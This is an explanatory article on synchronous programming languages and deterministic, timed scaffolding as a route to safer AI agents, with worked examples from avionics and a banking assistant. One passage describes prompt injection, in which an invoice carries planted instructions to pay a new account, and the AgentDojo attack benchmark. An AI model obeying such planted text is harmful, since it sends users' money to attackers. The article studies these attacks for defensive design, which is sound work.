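# Can a deterministic specification language make AI agents safe?

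## Synchronous languages and the parts of an AI agent

A synchronous language is a programming language for software that must respond repeatedly to its surroundings, such as an airliner's flight controls or a nuclear plant's protection system. A program runs as a series of discrete steps. The language's semantics, the mathematical definition of what each program does, treats every step as instantaneous and assigns it exactly one result for a given set of inputs and stored state. The compiler can check that each step has exactly one result before the program runs. French researchers designed the first three synchronous languages, Esterel, Lustre and Signal, in the 1980s.

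An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffolding and tools. The scaffolding is the ordinary program that builds the model's prompts, runs tools such as an email search or a bank transfer, and determines what happens next. The model can produce different text for the same request, and nobody can list in advance everything it might produce. But an engineer could in principle give the scaffolding a semantics as exact as Lustre's.

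Researchers disagree about how much safer that would make agents. They disagree about how much is lost by making an agent's control flow fixed (the order of its steps, including branches, repeats and stopping points), whether people's requirements can be turned into rules that a program can check, and whether an agent still gets its work done safely once a program blocks its bad actions.

### From block diagrams to programs

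Control software must run many parts at once, yet behave the same way every time. A plane's computer, for example, handles airspeed, stick position and engine data together. *Towards Coq-verified Esterel Semantics and Compiling* (Rieg and Berry, 2022) looks back to 1983, when Berry helped to create Esterel and most computer scientists assumed that concurrent parts run asynchronously, each at its own pace. The result can then depend on which part runs first. Suppose a shared number starts at 3 while one process adds 1 to it and another doubles it. The answer is 8 if the addition happens first and 7 if the doubling does. Testers may see 8 a thousand times before the software produces 7 in service.

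Esterel removes the race by requiring every active write to a shared signal within a step to happen before any read of it. If several parts write to the same signal, the combined value must not depend on the order of the writes. The result of adding 1 and doubling does depend on the order, so the programmer has to choose which comes first.

Lustre grew out of the block diagrams that control engineers already drew, in which boxes transform signals and wires carry them. *Programming Embedded Systems with Lustre*, a set of lecture notes by Bourke and Pouzet, shows Airbus drawings of this kind from the 1980s. Each drawing was exact, because it could be read as a set of equations over sequences of numbers, but no computer could run it. The Grenoble group behind Lustre, whose work dates from 1984, made the equations the program.

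Signal, which grew out of signal processing, is the most permissive of the three languages. *The Synchronous Languages 12 Years Later* (Benveniste, Caspi and colleagues, 2003) compares how each handles a signal that seems to depend on itself within a single step. Lustre forbids the dependency. Esterel allows it if the program still has one well-defined reaction in every situation it can reach. Signal treats a program as a set of constraints that may have no solution, one or several. This is useful for unfinished designs, and the compiler looks for a unique solution before it generates code.

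All three use the same model of execution. The program reads its inputs, computes, writes its outputs and waits for the next step. An input that arrives during a computation is held until the next step, so the inputs don't change while the program is computing. Each step is treated as instantaneous. Engineers justify this idealisation separately, by calculating the longest time a step could take on a given processor and checking that this is shorter than the gap between events. Inside the program, time is only an ordering of steps, and real time matters only for that check.

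### Programs as equations over streams

A Lustre variable stands for a stream, an endless sequence with one value per step. Operators such as `+` apply at each step, so if `Z = X + Y`, the fifth value of `Z` is the sum of the fifth values of `X` and `Y`. The expression `pre x` gives the value that `x` had at the previous step. At the first step there is no previous value, so `pre x` is undefined, which Lustre's designers write as *nil*. The arrow operator `->` can supply the missing first value, because `a -> b` takes its first value from `a` and all later values from `b`.

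Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet, in *Scade 6* (2017), introduce the operators with a one-line program:

```
nat = 0 -> 1 + pre nat;
```

At step 0 the arrow selects its left side, so `nat` is 0. At step 1 it selects the right side, 1 plus the previous value of `nat`, which gives 1. At step 2 the result is 2. The program counts, with $nat_0 = 0$ and $nat_n = 1 + nat_{n-1}$ for every later step. The equation defines `nat` in terms of itself, and it is sound only because `pre` refers to the previous step. Without `pre`, `nat` would have to equal itself plus one from step 1 onward.

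Their next example smooths a noisy signal by averaging each value with the one before. Lustre programmers package equations in a *node*, a reusable block with named inputs and outputs:

```
node sliding_average (x : real) returns (average : real);
let
  average = x -> (x + pre x) / 2.0;
tel
```

Here are both programs over five steps, with made-up readings for `x`:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
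| `pre nat` | nil | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| `nat` | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| `x` | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| `pre x` | nil | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| `(x + pre x) / 2.0` | nil | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| `average` | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |

The *nil* in the first column never reaches `average`, because the arrow takes the first value from `x`. A programmer could also give the sum its own equation, `s = x + pre x`, and write it above or below the other one. The order doesn't affect the output, because both equations hold at once in each step and the compiler works out the order of calculation. The running program only needs to store the last reading and whether this is the first step.

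### Four checks before the program runs

Scade 6, first released in 2008, is the modern industrial descendant of Lustre. It adds state machines, arrays and other conveniences to a core of stream equations. Its compiler runs four checks in a fixed order and stops if any of them fails.

Type checking, the first and most familiar check, rules out programs that add a number to a true-or-false value or read the ninth element of an eight-element array.

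The check on clocks is specific to this family of languages. A stream need not have a value at every step. For example, `x when h` keeps the values of `x` only at the steps where the condition `h` is true. That condition is the stream's clock. The compiler rejects `x + (x when h)` because the two sides have different clocks. If `h` were true at every other step and the machine paired values in order of arrival, the queue of unpaired values of `x` would keep growing, reaching about five hundred after a thousand steps. Streams with matching clocks don't need a queue. Colaço, Pagano and Pouzet point out that a program that passes the check can run in bounded memory, provided that any functions it imports from other languages do too.

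Causality analysis looks for variables that need their own current value. Some such equations have no solution (`x = x + 1`) and others have too many (`x = x`). Real cases look more innocent. Bourke and Pouzet give the example of a cruise control that sums its speed error over time:

```
aux = if rst then delta else delta + aux;
```

The programmer meant "add the error to the running total", but as an equation this makes `aux` depend on itself within one step. Replacing the last `aux` with `(0.0 -> pre aux)`, the total up to the previous step, removes this circular dependency. The check in compilers of this kind is deliberately coarse, and it also rejects `x = (1 + x) / 2`, which has exactly one solution, 1. *Functional Stream Semantics for a Synchronous Block-Diagram Compiler* (Bourke, Jeanmaire and Pouzet, 2025) lists this equation among those that would require the machine to solve constraints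 while running. If a program passes the check, the machine can compute every variable once, in an order the compiler fixes in advance.

Initialisation analysis tracks which streams might be undefined (*nil*) at step 0 and rejects a program if its final outputs might be. For example, `a and not pre a` detects the moment a signal switches on. If `a` is true at step 0, the result depends on whatever is in memory, so two runs with identical inputs could differ. Scade 6 accepts this detector as a component inside a larger program but not as the program's main node. Writing `false ->` in front of the expression fixes the problem. No algorithm can decide in every case whether an output depends on *nil*, so this check also rejects some programs whose outputs don't.

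The guarantee follows from the four together. A program's state consists of the values its `pre` operators hold, plus a few markers such as "this is the first step", and the program text fixes how many of these there are. At each step the clocks determine which streams have a value, the causal order says how to compute them, and the types make sure that each operation receives arguments of the right kind. Current inputs and current state therefore give one set of outputs and one next state:

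$$(o_n, s_{n+1}) = f(i_n, s_n)$$

Here $i_n$, $o_n$ and $s_n$ are the inputs, outputs and state at step $n$. Because no output depends on an undefined starting value, the sequence of inputs determines the sequence of outputs. Memory stays bounded because nothing queues and the number of stored values never grows.

This is also the sense of determinism that matters for agents. Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls a model deterministic if its initial state and inputs allow exactly one behaviour ("model" here means any mathematical description of a system, not a language model). The definition doesn't require that behaviour to be correct or safe, so a program that pays every invoice twice can be deterministic.

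### What the industrial record supports

Two French projects of the 1980s brought these languages into industry. Aerospatiale, now part of Airbus, was building the A320, the first commercial airliner with fly-by-wire controls, in which computers sit between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. Merlin-Gerin was writing safety software for a new series of nuclear plants. According to Benveniste and colleagues, neither company could find a suitable tool, so each built its own around synchronous block diagrams, and Merlin-Gerin's used Lustre. Maintaining such tools was not really either company's business, so the software firm Verilog eventually took over the work and produced the commercial product SCADE. By 2003 users had applied SCADE to part of the flight-control software of the Airbus A340-600 and to the track control of the Hong Kong subway.

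KCG, the code generator that first appeared in 1999, was the part of SCADE that mattered most to regulators. Aviation authorities expect evidence at every stage between a requirement and the code on board. They use DO-178C, the 2011 successor to DO-178B. *AC 20-115D*, the circular in which the American regulator, the FAA, recognises the standard, describes the guidance as a set of objectives, activities that satisfy them, and evidence that the objectives have been met. KCG is a *qualified* tool under this guidance, so a company need not check separately that the generated code matches the SCADE design. By 2017, Colaço and colleagues report, engineers had used SCADE and KCG in about a hundred avionics systems at level A, the level for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

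To qualify KCG, its developers wrote a detailed specification and a separate team tested the compiler against it. In *A Constructive State-based Semantics and Interpreter for a Synchronous Data-flow Language* (2023), Colaço, Mendler and colleagues warn readers not to confuse this with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Such a proof exists for a core of Lustre. In *A Formally Verified Compiler for Lustre* (2017), Bourke, Brun and colleagues present Vélus, a compiler they built inside a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every line of a mathematical proof. They proved that if Vélus accepts a program, and the program's equations turn a stream of well-typed inputs into a certain stream of outputs, then the compiled assembly code reads those inputs and writes exactly those outputs, however long it runs.

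The proof covers only programs that are free of run-time errors. For example, one node might count down 3, 2, 1, 0 unless something resets it, while a second node divides 42 by the count. Both nodes pass every check described above, but the division fails when the count reaches zero. The 2017 theorem did not apply to such a program, because the program's equations have no valid output. In 2025 Bourke and colleagues restated the theorem to make freedom from run-time errors an explicit condition, which the programmer has to establish. They also supplied a simple test that is sufficient to establish it. Among other things, the test requires every integer division to have a constant divisor other than zero or minus one.

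It is hard to say how much of aviation's safety record is due to synchronous languages, because certification involves so much else. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that between the introduction of DO-178B in 1992 and the time of writing, nobody had attributed a death to the faulty implementation of software requirements. That record is impressive, but it leaves out accidents in which the software met its requirements and the requirements were wrong. The article also says that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development, and that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement. A compiler can guarantee that a landing-gear controller has one output for every input, but it cannot detect that the requirements omit what should happen on a flooded runway.

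The program also still has to be tested. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels et al., 2009) describes how Airbus breaks system requirements into high-level and then low-level ones. Engineers normally verify the finished program by running it against both, on the real computer or a close copy of it. Airbus checks the timing assumption separately by calculating the longest possible execution time with a tool that includes a model of the target processor and its memory controller. This is feasible because engineers chose and studied the processor beforehand.

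Even a known machine can break the assumptions. Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that determinism is a property of models, never of physical systems. In late 2025, after an A320 pitched down without any command from the crew, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation may corrupt data that the flight controls depend on. According to Aviation Week's *EASA Orders Immediate Airbus A320 Flight Control Software Changes*, the computer involved had the newest software, and Airbus found that going back to the previous version removed the risk. No language's semantics covers this case, because every semantics depends on memory keeping what the program put there. Protection against such corruption has to come from hardware or from software designed to handle it.

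The aviation record suggests that synchronous languages prevent a class of unexpected differences between the design and the running code when engineers know what they want, can write it as equations and understand the machine. Engineers only partly understand an AI agent, because one of its components is a language model.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a user asks a banking assistant to pay today's invoice from the electrician. The table lists the stages of handling that request and shows what could differ if everything were rerun from the same starting point.

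| Step | Part at work | What happens | What a second run could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scaffolding | Joins its standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request into one prompt | Nothing |
| 2 | Model | Produces text that calls for an email search | The search terms, or the choice of tool |
| 3 | Scaffolding | Recognises the tool call and starts the search | Nothing, given the same text |
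| 4 | Email service | Returns the invoice | The contents of the inbox; a time-out |
| 5 | Scaffolding | Adds the invoice to the prompt and calls the model again | Nothing, given the same invoice |
| 6 | Model | Produces text that calls for a transfer of £240 to an account | The amount, the account, or whether to pay at all |
| 7 | Scaffolding | Sends the order to the bank | Nothing, given the same text |
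| 8 | Bank | Makes the transfer and returns a receipt | A refusal, or a delay |
| 9 | Model | Produces a closing message with no tool call in it, so the scaffolding stops | The wording; a further tool call |

Chance enters an agent at the language model, which produces a reply one fragment of text at a time. The model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats with the longer text. An operator can remove most of the variation by always taking the most likely fragment, though rounding differences on shared servers can still change the choice when two fragments are almost equally likely. This does not make the output any more correct, because if the most likely account number is wrong, the agent will send the money to that account every time.

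The outside world is the other source of variation, through the inbox and the bank. The scaffolding adds none if its developer keeps it deterministic, but many developers don't. If the scaffolding runs two searches at once and pastes the results into the prompt in order of arrival, network delays determine which result comes first in the prompt. This is the same kind of race as the earlier one between the addition and the doubling.

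Lee points out that whether an agent is deterministic depends on what one counts as an input. If the input is the user's request, the agent is not deterministic, because the same request can end in different payments. An engineer can instead treat each reply from the model as an input to the scaffolding, just as a flight computer treats each airspeed reading as an input. Flight software is deterministic even though nobody can predict the wind, because the wind is not part of the program. On this view, the scaffolding fits the equation above. Its state is the conversation so far, its inputs are the model's replies and the tools' results, and its outputs are prompts and tool calls. Every proposal to apply synchronous methods to agents needs some version of this boundary between the model and the scaffolding.

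The comparison with a sensor is helpful but limited. An airspeed reading is one number, and engineers know its plausible range and how the instrument fails. A model's reply can be any text, including a well-formed order to empty the account, and handling that order deterministically does not prevent the program from carrying it out. Many designs therefore place a guard between steps 6 and 7, a program that checks each action before it takes effect and permits, changes or refuses it.

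The other difference is that strangers can write to the sensor. The electrician's email reaches the model as text in the same prompt as the user's request, and the model cannot reliably distinguish material it should read from instructions it should follow. If someone has added an instruction to the invoice for any assistant to send the money to a new account, the model may comply. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the model will read so that the model acts on it as an instruction. In the table, the attack enters at step 4 and causes harm at step 7, even though the scaffolding works exactly as its author wrote it throughout.

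### Traces, safety and liveness

Judging whether an agent behaved well requires a record of what it did. A trace is such a record, listing the agent's inputs, tool calls and results in order. For the payment, the trace would contain the request, the email search, the invoice, the transfer and the receipt. Requirements can then be stated as claims about traces, and computer scientists sort these requirements into two kinds.

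A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as "no money goes to an account the user has not approved". If an agent violates it, one can identify the event in the trace where the violation occurred, and nothing later undoes it. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as "the electrician gets paid". No unfinished trace can refute it, since the payment might still come. Adding a time limit turns it into a safety property, because if the electrician must be paid within twenty steps, the failure is plain at step twenty-one. The distinction matters for agents because they can satisfy many safety properties by doing nothing. For example, an assistant that refuses every request never pays a fraudster, but it also fails to pay the electrician.

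Temporal logic is a formal notation for statements about order in time. Avionics engineers already use it: Moy and Ledinot mention that a requirement such as "the program is never in error state E1" can become a temporal-logic formula over traces. A rule for the payment agent might look like this:

$$G\,(pay \rightarrow O\,approve)$$

$G$ stands for "at every step", the arrow for "if … then", and $O$ for "now or at some earlier step". The formula means that at every step, if a payment happens, then an approval has happened at that step or before it. The trace *request, approve, pay* satisfies the formula, but *request, pay, approve* violates it at the second event because the approval comes after the payment.

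The same rule fits into two lines of Lustre, where `approve` and `pay` are streams that are true at the steps when those events occur:

```
approved = approve -> (approve or pre approved);
ok       = not pay or approved;
```

The first equation records whether an approval has ever happened, and the second is false at exactly the steps where the rule fails. Both equations pass the four checks, and the running program needs very little memory, however long the trace grows. Such a checker is deterministic even when the system it monitors is not, which is much of the appeal of putting formal languages around a model.

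Under these two lines, one approval licenses every later payment, to anyone and for any sum. A better rule would require the approval to match the payee and the amount, and an even better one would also use up each approval after one payment. The formula also doesn't define what counts as an approval. If the scaffolding records one whenever the model writes that the user has agreed, the rule can hold on every trace even if the user never agreed. Aviation requirements have the same problem, but a request in ordinary English can be misunderstood in far more ways than the state of a landing gear.

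Much of the evidence about agents comes from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and two of them matter most here. AgentDojo, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, gives an agent everyday tasks in settings such as email, banking and travel booking, and hides an attacker's instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. It measures how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds.

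τ-bench, which Shunyu Yao and colleagues published the same year, casts the agent as a customer-service worker for a shop or an airline, with a written policy to follow and a second language model playing the customer. It compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the state that correct handling would have produced, and it repeats each task to measure how often the agent gets it right every time.

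## The case for running an agent in deterministic, timed steps

The proposal closest to avionics treats each model reply, and the time it arrives, as inputs to deterministic scaffolding. This could make the scaffolding about as testable as flight software, though the model itself would be no more reliable. When an agent misbehaved, an engineer could rerun the episode and see which part was at fault.

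Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Driving Coach*, built a system of this kind, in which a language model coaches a learner driver in a simulated car. They describe its behaviour with one equation:

$$y(t) = F(x_i, i_h(t), i_c(t), i_a(t))$$

Here $y(t)$ is what the whole system does at step $t$, and $x_i$ is its initial state. The three inputs are the human driver's behaviour $i_h$, the readings from the car and its surroundings $i_c$, and the coach's output $i_a$. The equation describes a deterministic system. Each input must represent its whole history up to step $t$, because the car's speed at step 50 depends on whether the driver braked at step 20.

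The proposal is meaningful only if the inputs are few enough to record and enter at places the designer chose, because any program is deterministic if one counts enough things as inputs, including the order in which the processor ran its threads. It is practical to log an agent's replies and tool results with timestamps, but much less practical to log every thread-scheduling decision the operating system makes. The engineering work is to make the shorter log sufficient to determine the outcome. Edwards, in *On Determinism*, describes determinism as a boundary where the designer hands control to the implementation. Whatever could change the outcome belongs on the designer's side, and the machine can do the rest in any order.

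### Two results in either order

Ordinary concurrent code easily leaves the order of important events undetermined. *Deterministic Coordination across Multiple Timelines* (Lohstroh, Bateni and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an aircraft door that responds to two commands. *Disarm* stops the emergency slide from deploying, and *open* opens the door. The cockpit sends *disarm* and then *open*, and over a single reliable connection they arrive in that order. But if an engineer routes *disarm* through a relay, perhaps to check that a boarding ramp is in place, *open* can arrive first and deploy the slide at the gate.

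The payment assistant can fail in the same way. Suppose its scaffolding looks up the electrician's account number in two places at once, the emailed invoice and the user's address book. Each result overwrites a variable called `account`, and the transfer goes out once both lookups finish. The programmer wants the address book to take priority, since anyone can send an invoice. In testing, the address book lookup always finishes last, so its result replaces the one from the invoice. But if the mail server is slow one day, the invoice lookup finishes last, and the money goes to whatever account the invoice gives.

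Lohstroh and colleagues work on Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating concurrent programs that removes this kind of race. Its programs consist of *reactors*, components with private state that communicate only through declared input and output ports. A reactor contains *reactions*, pieces of ordinary code that run when something arrives at a port. In simplified form, the payment component might look like this:

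```
reactor Payment {
  input invoice: string
  input address_book: string
  output transfer: string
  state account: string

  reaction(invoice)      {= account = invoice =}
  reaction(address_book) {= account = address_book =}
  reaction(invoice, address_book) -> transfer {= transfer = account =}
}
```

Every event carries a *tag*, which is a timestamp in logical time, and the program handles events in the order of their tags. A reaction takes no logical time, so its outputs have the same tag as the event that triggered it. If one request triggers both lookups, both results therefore reach `Payment` with the same tag, whichever server answered first. When several reactions in one reactor have the same tag, they run in the order in which the programmer wrote them. The address book overwrites the invoice, and only then does the third reaction send the transfer. With made-up response times,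 two runs would compare as follows:

| Run | Mail server answers after | Address book answers after | Ordinary code pays | Lingua Franca pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 s | 1.2 s | The address-book account | The address-book account |
| 2 | 2.0 s | 1.2 s | The account on the invoice | The address-book account |

The drawback is that nothing in this program can move on to a later tag until the slower server has answered. Designers can reduce this waiting by splitting the system into separate programs and putting a logical delay on the connection between them. *Exploration of Approaches for Robustness and Safety* (Quiros, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a factory robot that has to respond to an emergency-stop pedal within 3 milliseconds while a slower vision program looks for people nearby. A 10-millisecond delay on the vision program's messages lets the robot arm keep responding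 to the pedal while the vision program works, provided that vision and network together take no more than 10 milliseconds.

The guarantee also depends on how the results enter the program. Lingua Franca can also receive outside events through a *physical action*, which tags each event with the clock time of its arrival. A developer who used physical actions for the two lookups would bring the bug back, because a late invoice would get a later tag and overwrite the address book. The program would still be deterministic, since the same tagged inputs would always produce the same payment. An engineer could reproduce the error from the log, but the language would not have prevented it.

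Lingua Franca's compiler checks much less than Lustre's. It reads the header of each reaction, which lists the ports the reaction may use, and rejects programs whose dependencies form a loop, as Scade's causality check does. It doesn't read the code inside the reaction, which can be C, C++, Python, TypeScript or Rust. This makes it easy to wrap an agent's existing Python code, but a reaction that draws a random number or shares a hidden variable with another reactor can break the guarantee of determinism, and the compiler won't detect it. Lohstroh and colleagues accept this and aim to make such mistakes unlikely to happen by accident.

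*Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to run programs written for ROS 2, a widely used robotics framework, under Lingua Franca without changing their code. On a reference system modelled on self-driving software, ROS 2 ran the components' code in an order that differed between runs, while Lingua Franca kept the order the same. The conversion fails for designs in which several components send to one channel and the receiver can't tell which one sent each message.

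### Replay and its limits

Quiros and colleagues, who include Lee, list the benefits he claims for determinism. Among them are repeatability, fault detection, composability and "predictability (sometimes)".

The most immediate benefit for agents is replay. During the original run, the scaffolding logs every model reply and tool result with its tag. To replay the run, an engineer starts the same scaffolding in the same state, disconnects the model and the bank, and feeds in the logged entries in order. The scaffolding rebuilds the same prompts and issues the same tool calls, which no longer reach the bank. If the money went to the wrong account, the engineer can stop at the event where `account` changed. Replay requires no model calls, so it works even if the provider has since withdrawn the model.

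A collection of such logs also serves as a test suite. Lohstroh and colleagues point out that a set of tagged inputs has one correct response, so a test can compare the system's response with the correct one. *Determinism in software engineering* notes that when outputs vary on fixed inputs, the test program has to allow for the variation, which makes it more complex and leaves more room for mistakes. A team could run a new guard against a thousand recorded attacks overnight and see which transfers it would have blocked.

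Replay stops being valid at the first point where the new scaffolding behaves differently from the old. Suppose the new guard refuses the electrician's payment. The log still contains the bank's receipt and the model's closing message, but both were recorded after the payment went through. Finding out how the model would have responded to a refusal means calling it again. Replay can therefore show that a guard would have caught an old attack, but not that the agent would still have finished the task.

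Composability means that deterministic components remain deterministic when connected. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* observes that engineers who connect software to physical machinery combine deterministic models, such as differential equations and single-threaded programs, in ways that lose determinism. Connected reactors remain deterministic as long as their connections contain no loop without a delay. If separate teams tested an agent's search and payment components, joining the two would introduce no new orderings to test.

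Deterministic, timed steps also make faults easier to detect. When Lingua Franca runs across several machines, its guarantee of determinism depends on stated limits on network delay, clock error and the running time of some of the code. If a component receives messages out of tag order, the system has exceeded one of those limits, and the program can respond.

Making existing software deterministic takes a lot of work. Riot Games' *Determinism in League of Legends* reports that several engineers spent almost a year making the online game's server deterministic. Afterward, they could record real games and play them back, and the codebase was easier to maintain. An agent's scaffolding is usually much smaller than a game server, so the work should take less time. But there is little evidence on how often race conditions in scaffolding cause agents to fail, so it is hard to say how much the work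 would be worth.

### The driving coach

Prahlad and colleagues put a language model inside this kind of framework and measured the results. Their program has four reactors: the driver, the car, the environment and the coach. The simulated driver looks at the road every 100 milliseconds and takes another 500 milliseconds to act. The coach calls the model, which has to answer with one signal word and one sentence for the driver. If the word is NONE, the coach does not intervene. If it is WARNING, the coach passes the sentence to the driver, at most once a second. If it is ACTUATE, the coach operates the car itself, which takes effect after 200 milliseconds.

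A correct answer can come too late to be useful, so the call to the model has a deadline. In Lingua Franca, a deadline limits how far the physical clock may run past an event's tag. When a reaction misses its deadline, backup code called a *deadline handler* takes over. The coach's handler uses fixed rules, such as braking hard or pulling over.

The researchers tested three Llama 3 models, from a family of open models that Meta released in 2024. The models have 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The researchers ran each model 300 times on a local workstation and used its longest reply time as the deadline. In the main scenario, the car starts 100 metres from a stop sign, travelling at 10 metres per second, and the driver follows a fixed script.

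| Model | Deadline | Distance covered in that time at 10 m/s | Result at the stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 186 ms | 1.9 m | The car failed to stop |
| Llama 3 8B | 250 ms | 2.5 m | The car stopped, after more instructions and interventions |
| Llama 3 70B | 613 ms | 6.1 m | The car stopped closer to the sign, with fewer of both |

In the second scenario, the driver had to slow from 18 to 11 metres per second before a speed-limit sign. In the third, the driver had to check to the right and change lanes at a steady 18 metres per second. The 1B model led to unsafe driving in both scenarios, and the 70B model again needed fewer interventions than the 8B model.

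The system behaved identically, down to the deadlines it missed, whenever the model's replies, their timing and the driver's behaviour were identical. It missed deadlines even though each was as long as the slowest of 300 trial runs. Prahlad and colleagues attribute the misses to the overhead of the surrounding program, calling the model again every 100 milliseconds, and slower replies when the car's motion was changing quickly. The lane change produced the most misses.

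Lohstroh and colleagues, by contrast, say that deadlines let nondeterminism back in, because whether a reaction is late depends on things outside the language's semantics. The two accounts differ only in what they count as an input. Prahlad and colleagues include the time each reply took, so a late reply is a different input. Lee makes a similar point about outputs, saying that a system's behaviour can't be defined without specifying who is observing it. If two runs make payments in the same order but one takes an hour longer, an observer who sees only the order would call them the same, while one who also measures time would call them different.

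The determinism result mostly confirms that the program follows the semantics of reactors, which already guarantee determinism. The comparison between the larger models is weaker evidence, because it rests on representative runs with a scripted driver and reports no failure rates. The 1B model's failure is the most instructive result, because the car failed to stop even though the framework worked as intended. With the same replies and the same driver, it would fail the same way every time.

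The prompt for the stop-sign scenario tells the model to answer ACTUATE if the car is within 25 metres of the sign and faster than 2.5 metres per second, WARNING if the speed is outside certain limits when the car is 50 to 60 metres away or more than 99 metres away, and NONE in every other case. A few lines of ordinary code could apply these rules instantly and without error. The rules also have a gap between 25 and 50 metres from the sign, where the correct answer is NONE at any speed. A model that followed the prompt perfectly would not warn a driver going far too fast 40 metres from the sign, and a deterministic framework would faithfully reproduce that omission.

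### Five assumptions from avionics

Flight software's guarantees depend partly on the conditions it runs in. Engineers can bound its reaction time and memory, its components stay the same, its signals are typed and mostly numeric, and its designers know the machine it controls. None of these conditions holds for an agent as it stands, though some have reasonable substitutes.

Engineers can calculate the longest time a step could take on a flight computer, but they can only measure how long a language model takes. The coach's missed deadlines show that a maximum over 300 runs guarantees little. Response times would be even harder to bound for a model on a remote server shared with other customers. *PRETVM* (Lin, Jellum and colleagues, 2024) compiles some Lingua Franca programs into schedules with guaranteed timing. But the programmer has to supply a worst-case time for every reaction, and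 the method does not support the actions through which outside events arrive at irregular times.

A deadline handler is the practical substitute, since it limits how long the system waits for a reply. Its value depends on having a safe fallback, such as braking in a car. A payment assistant can stop and tell the user, but if the deadline passes while the bank is processing a transfer, the money may already have gone, and a second attempt could pay the electrician twice. The scaffolding therefore needs a way to check the transfer's status with the bank, or an order number that lets the bank recognise a repeated request.

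A Lustre program also keeps the same components from start to finish, whereas an agent may start helper agents or pick up new tools as it runs. Even the agent's own code can change while it works. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes how this complicated releases of Claude Research, an Anthropic system with long-running agents, because an update could reach them mid-task. The simplest remedy is to let each task finish on the version it started on.

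Helpers that appear during a run are harder to handle. *Timetide* (Kenwright, Roop and colleagues, 2025) describes a synchronous language for distributed systems that keeps the strict rule that the program text fixes the number of threads and every thread lasts as long as the program. Programs can then be translated into Esterel and checked with Esterel's verification tools. A looser rule suits agents better. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) defines a small language that describes which agent sends what to whom, and keeps the unpredictable model and tool calls separate from that structure. From one overall description, the method generates a program for each agent, and these programs can never deadlock, meaning they can't all end up waiting for one another. A model can write a new description during a run, and the same guarantee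 applies. It covers only the exchange of messages, so agents could follow the protocol perfectly and agree on a wrong diagnosis.

Memory is a problem because an agent's main state is its conversation, which grows with every call. Every model has a context window, a maximum length of text it can take in, so the scaffolding eventually has to cut some of it. Always dropping the oldest text is deterministic, but that text may include the user's instruction never to spend more than £500. If the model writes a summary instead, the summary is one more unpredictable input. Lingua Franca doesn't limit memory, because the code inside a reaction can store any amount of data. A safer design keeps the important facts in a few declared variables outside the conversation, as the two-line approval monitor in Lustre does.

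Some of the benefit of types carries over to a model's replies. The coach's designers came close to a typed signal when they asked the model for one of three words, because a program can reject any other word. A payment assistant could require a payee from the user's address book and an amount between £0 and £500. These checks control the form of a reply and exclude some bad values, but a £240 payment to the wrong electrician in the address book would still pass.

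They help even less when agents write to one another in ordinary language. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that in older theories of coordination, a component either sent the wrong message or it didn't. Between language models, the meaning of a message can drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any single step, and no type checker can detect that drift.

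The last assumption concerns what control engineers call the *plant*, the thing under control. The coach's simulated car obeys two equations:

$$v_{n+1} = v_n + a\,\Delta t \qquad s_{n+1} = s_n + v_n\,\Delta t$$

Here $v$ is speed, $s$ is distance travelled, $\Delta t$ is the step length, and the acceleration $a$ takes one of six values, from −9 metres per second squared for emergency braking to 4 for strong acceleration. A designer can work out what any command will do before the coach issues it. Nobody has equations like these for an inbox or the web, where other people act at the same time and some of them may want the agent to fail.

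The nearest substitute is to write assumptions into the program and check them as it runs. The assistant could read the account balance just before and after a payment, and call a fault handler if the balance has not fallen by £240. This detects only the problems that somebody thought to check for, and often only after the action. It is the weakest of the five substitutes, and it applies to the part of the system where an agent does harm.

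### Whether the model itself could be repeatable

A more ambitious version of the proposal would make the model deterministic too, so that the same prompt always gave the same reply. On ordinary servers, replies can vary even when the model always chooses the most likely fragment of text, which in theory should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in 2025, describes a test in which a large open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random choice switched off. It gave 80 different replies. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 fragments. At the next one, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and the other 8 said "New York City".

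The cause is how computers round numbers. Because they keep a limited number of digits, the order of an addition can change its result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, but subtracting $10^{20}$ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that when a model produces text, the order changes with the size of the batch of user requests that the server handles together, which depends on how busy the server is. The order doesn't depend on which of the graphics chip's many cores finish first, as was commonly thought. The server is deterministic if everyone's requests count as the input, but a single user sees only their own request and gets varying replies.

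The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For instance, the software can always cut a long sum into pieces of the same length, instead of choosing the number of pieces to keep the chip busy. With this change, all 1,000 replies were identical, but the model ran more slowly. In a speed test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the first version of the new software and 42 with an improved one. The researchers had not yet put much effort into speed.

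Even then, the replies are repeatable only on the same hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can also change a model's replies. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different line of reasoning. So an engineer who wants to reproduce a payment from last year should use the recorded reply rather than run the model again.

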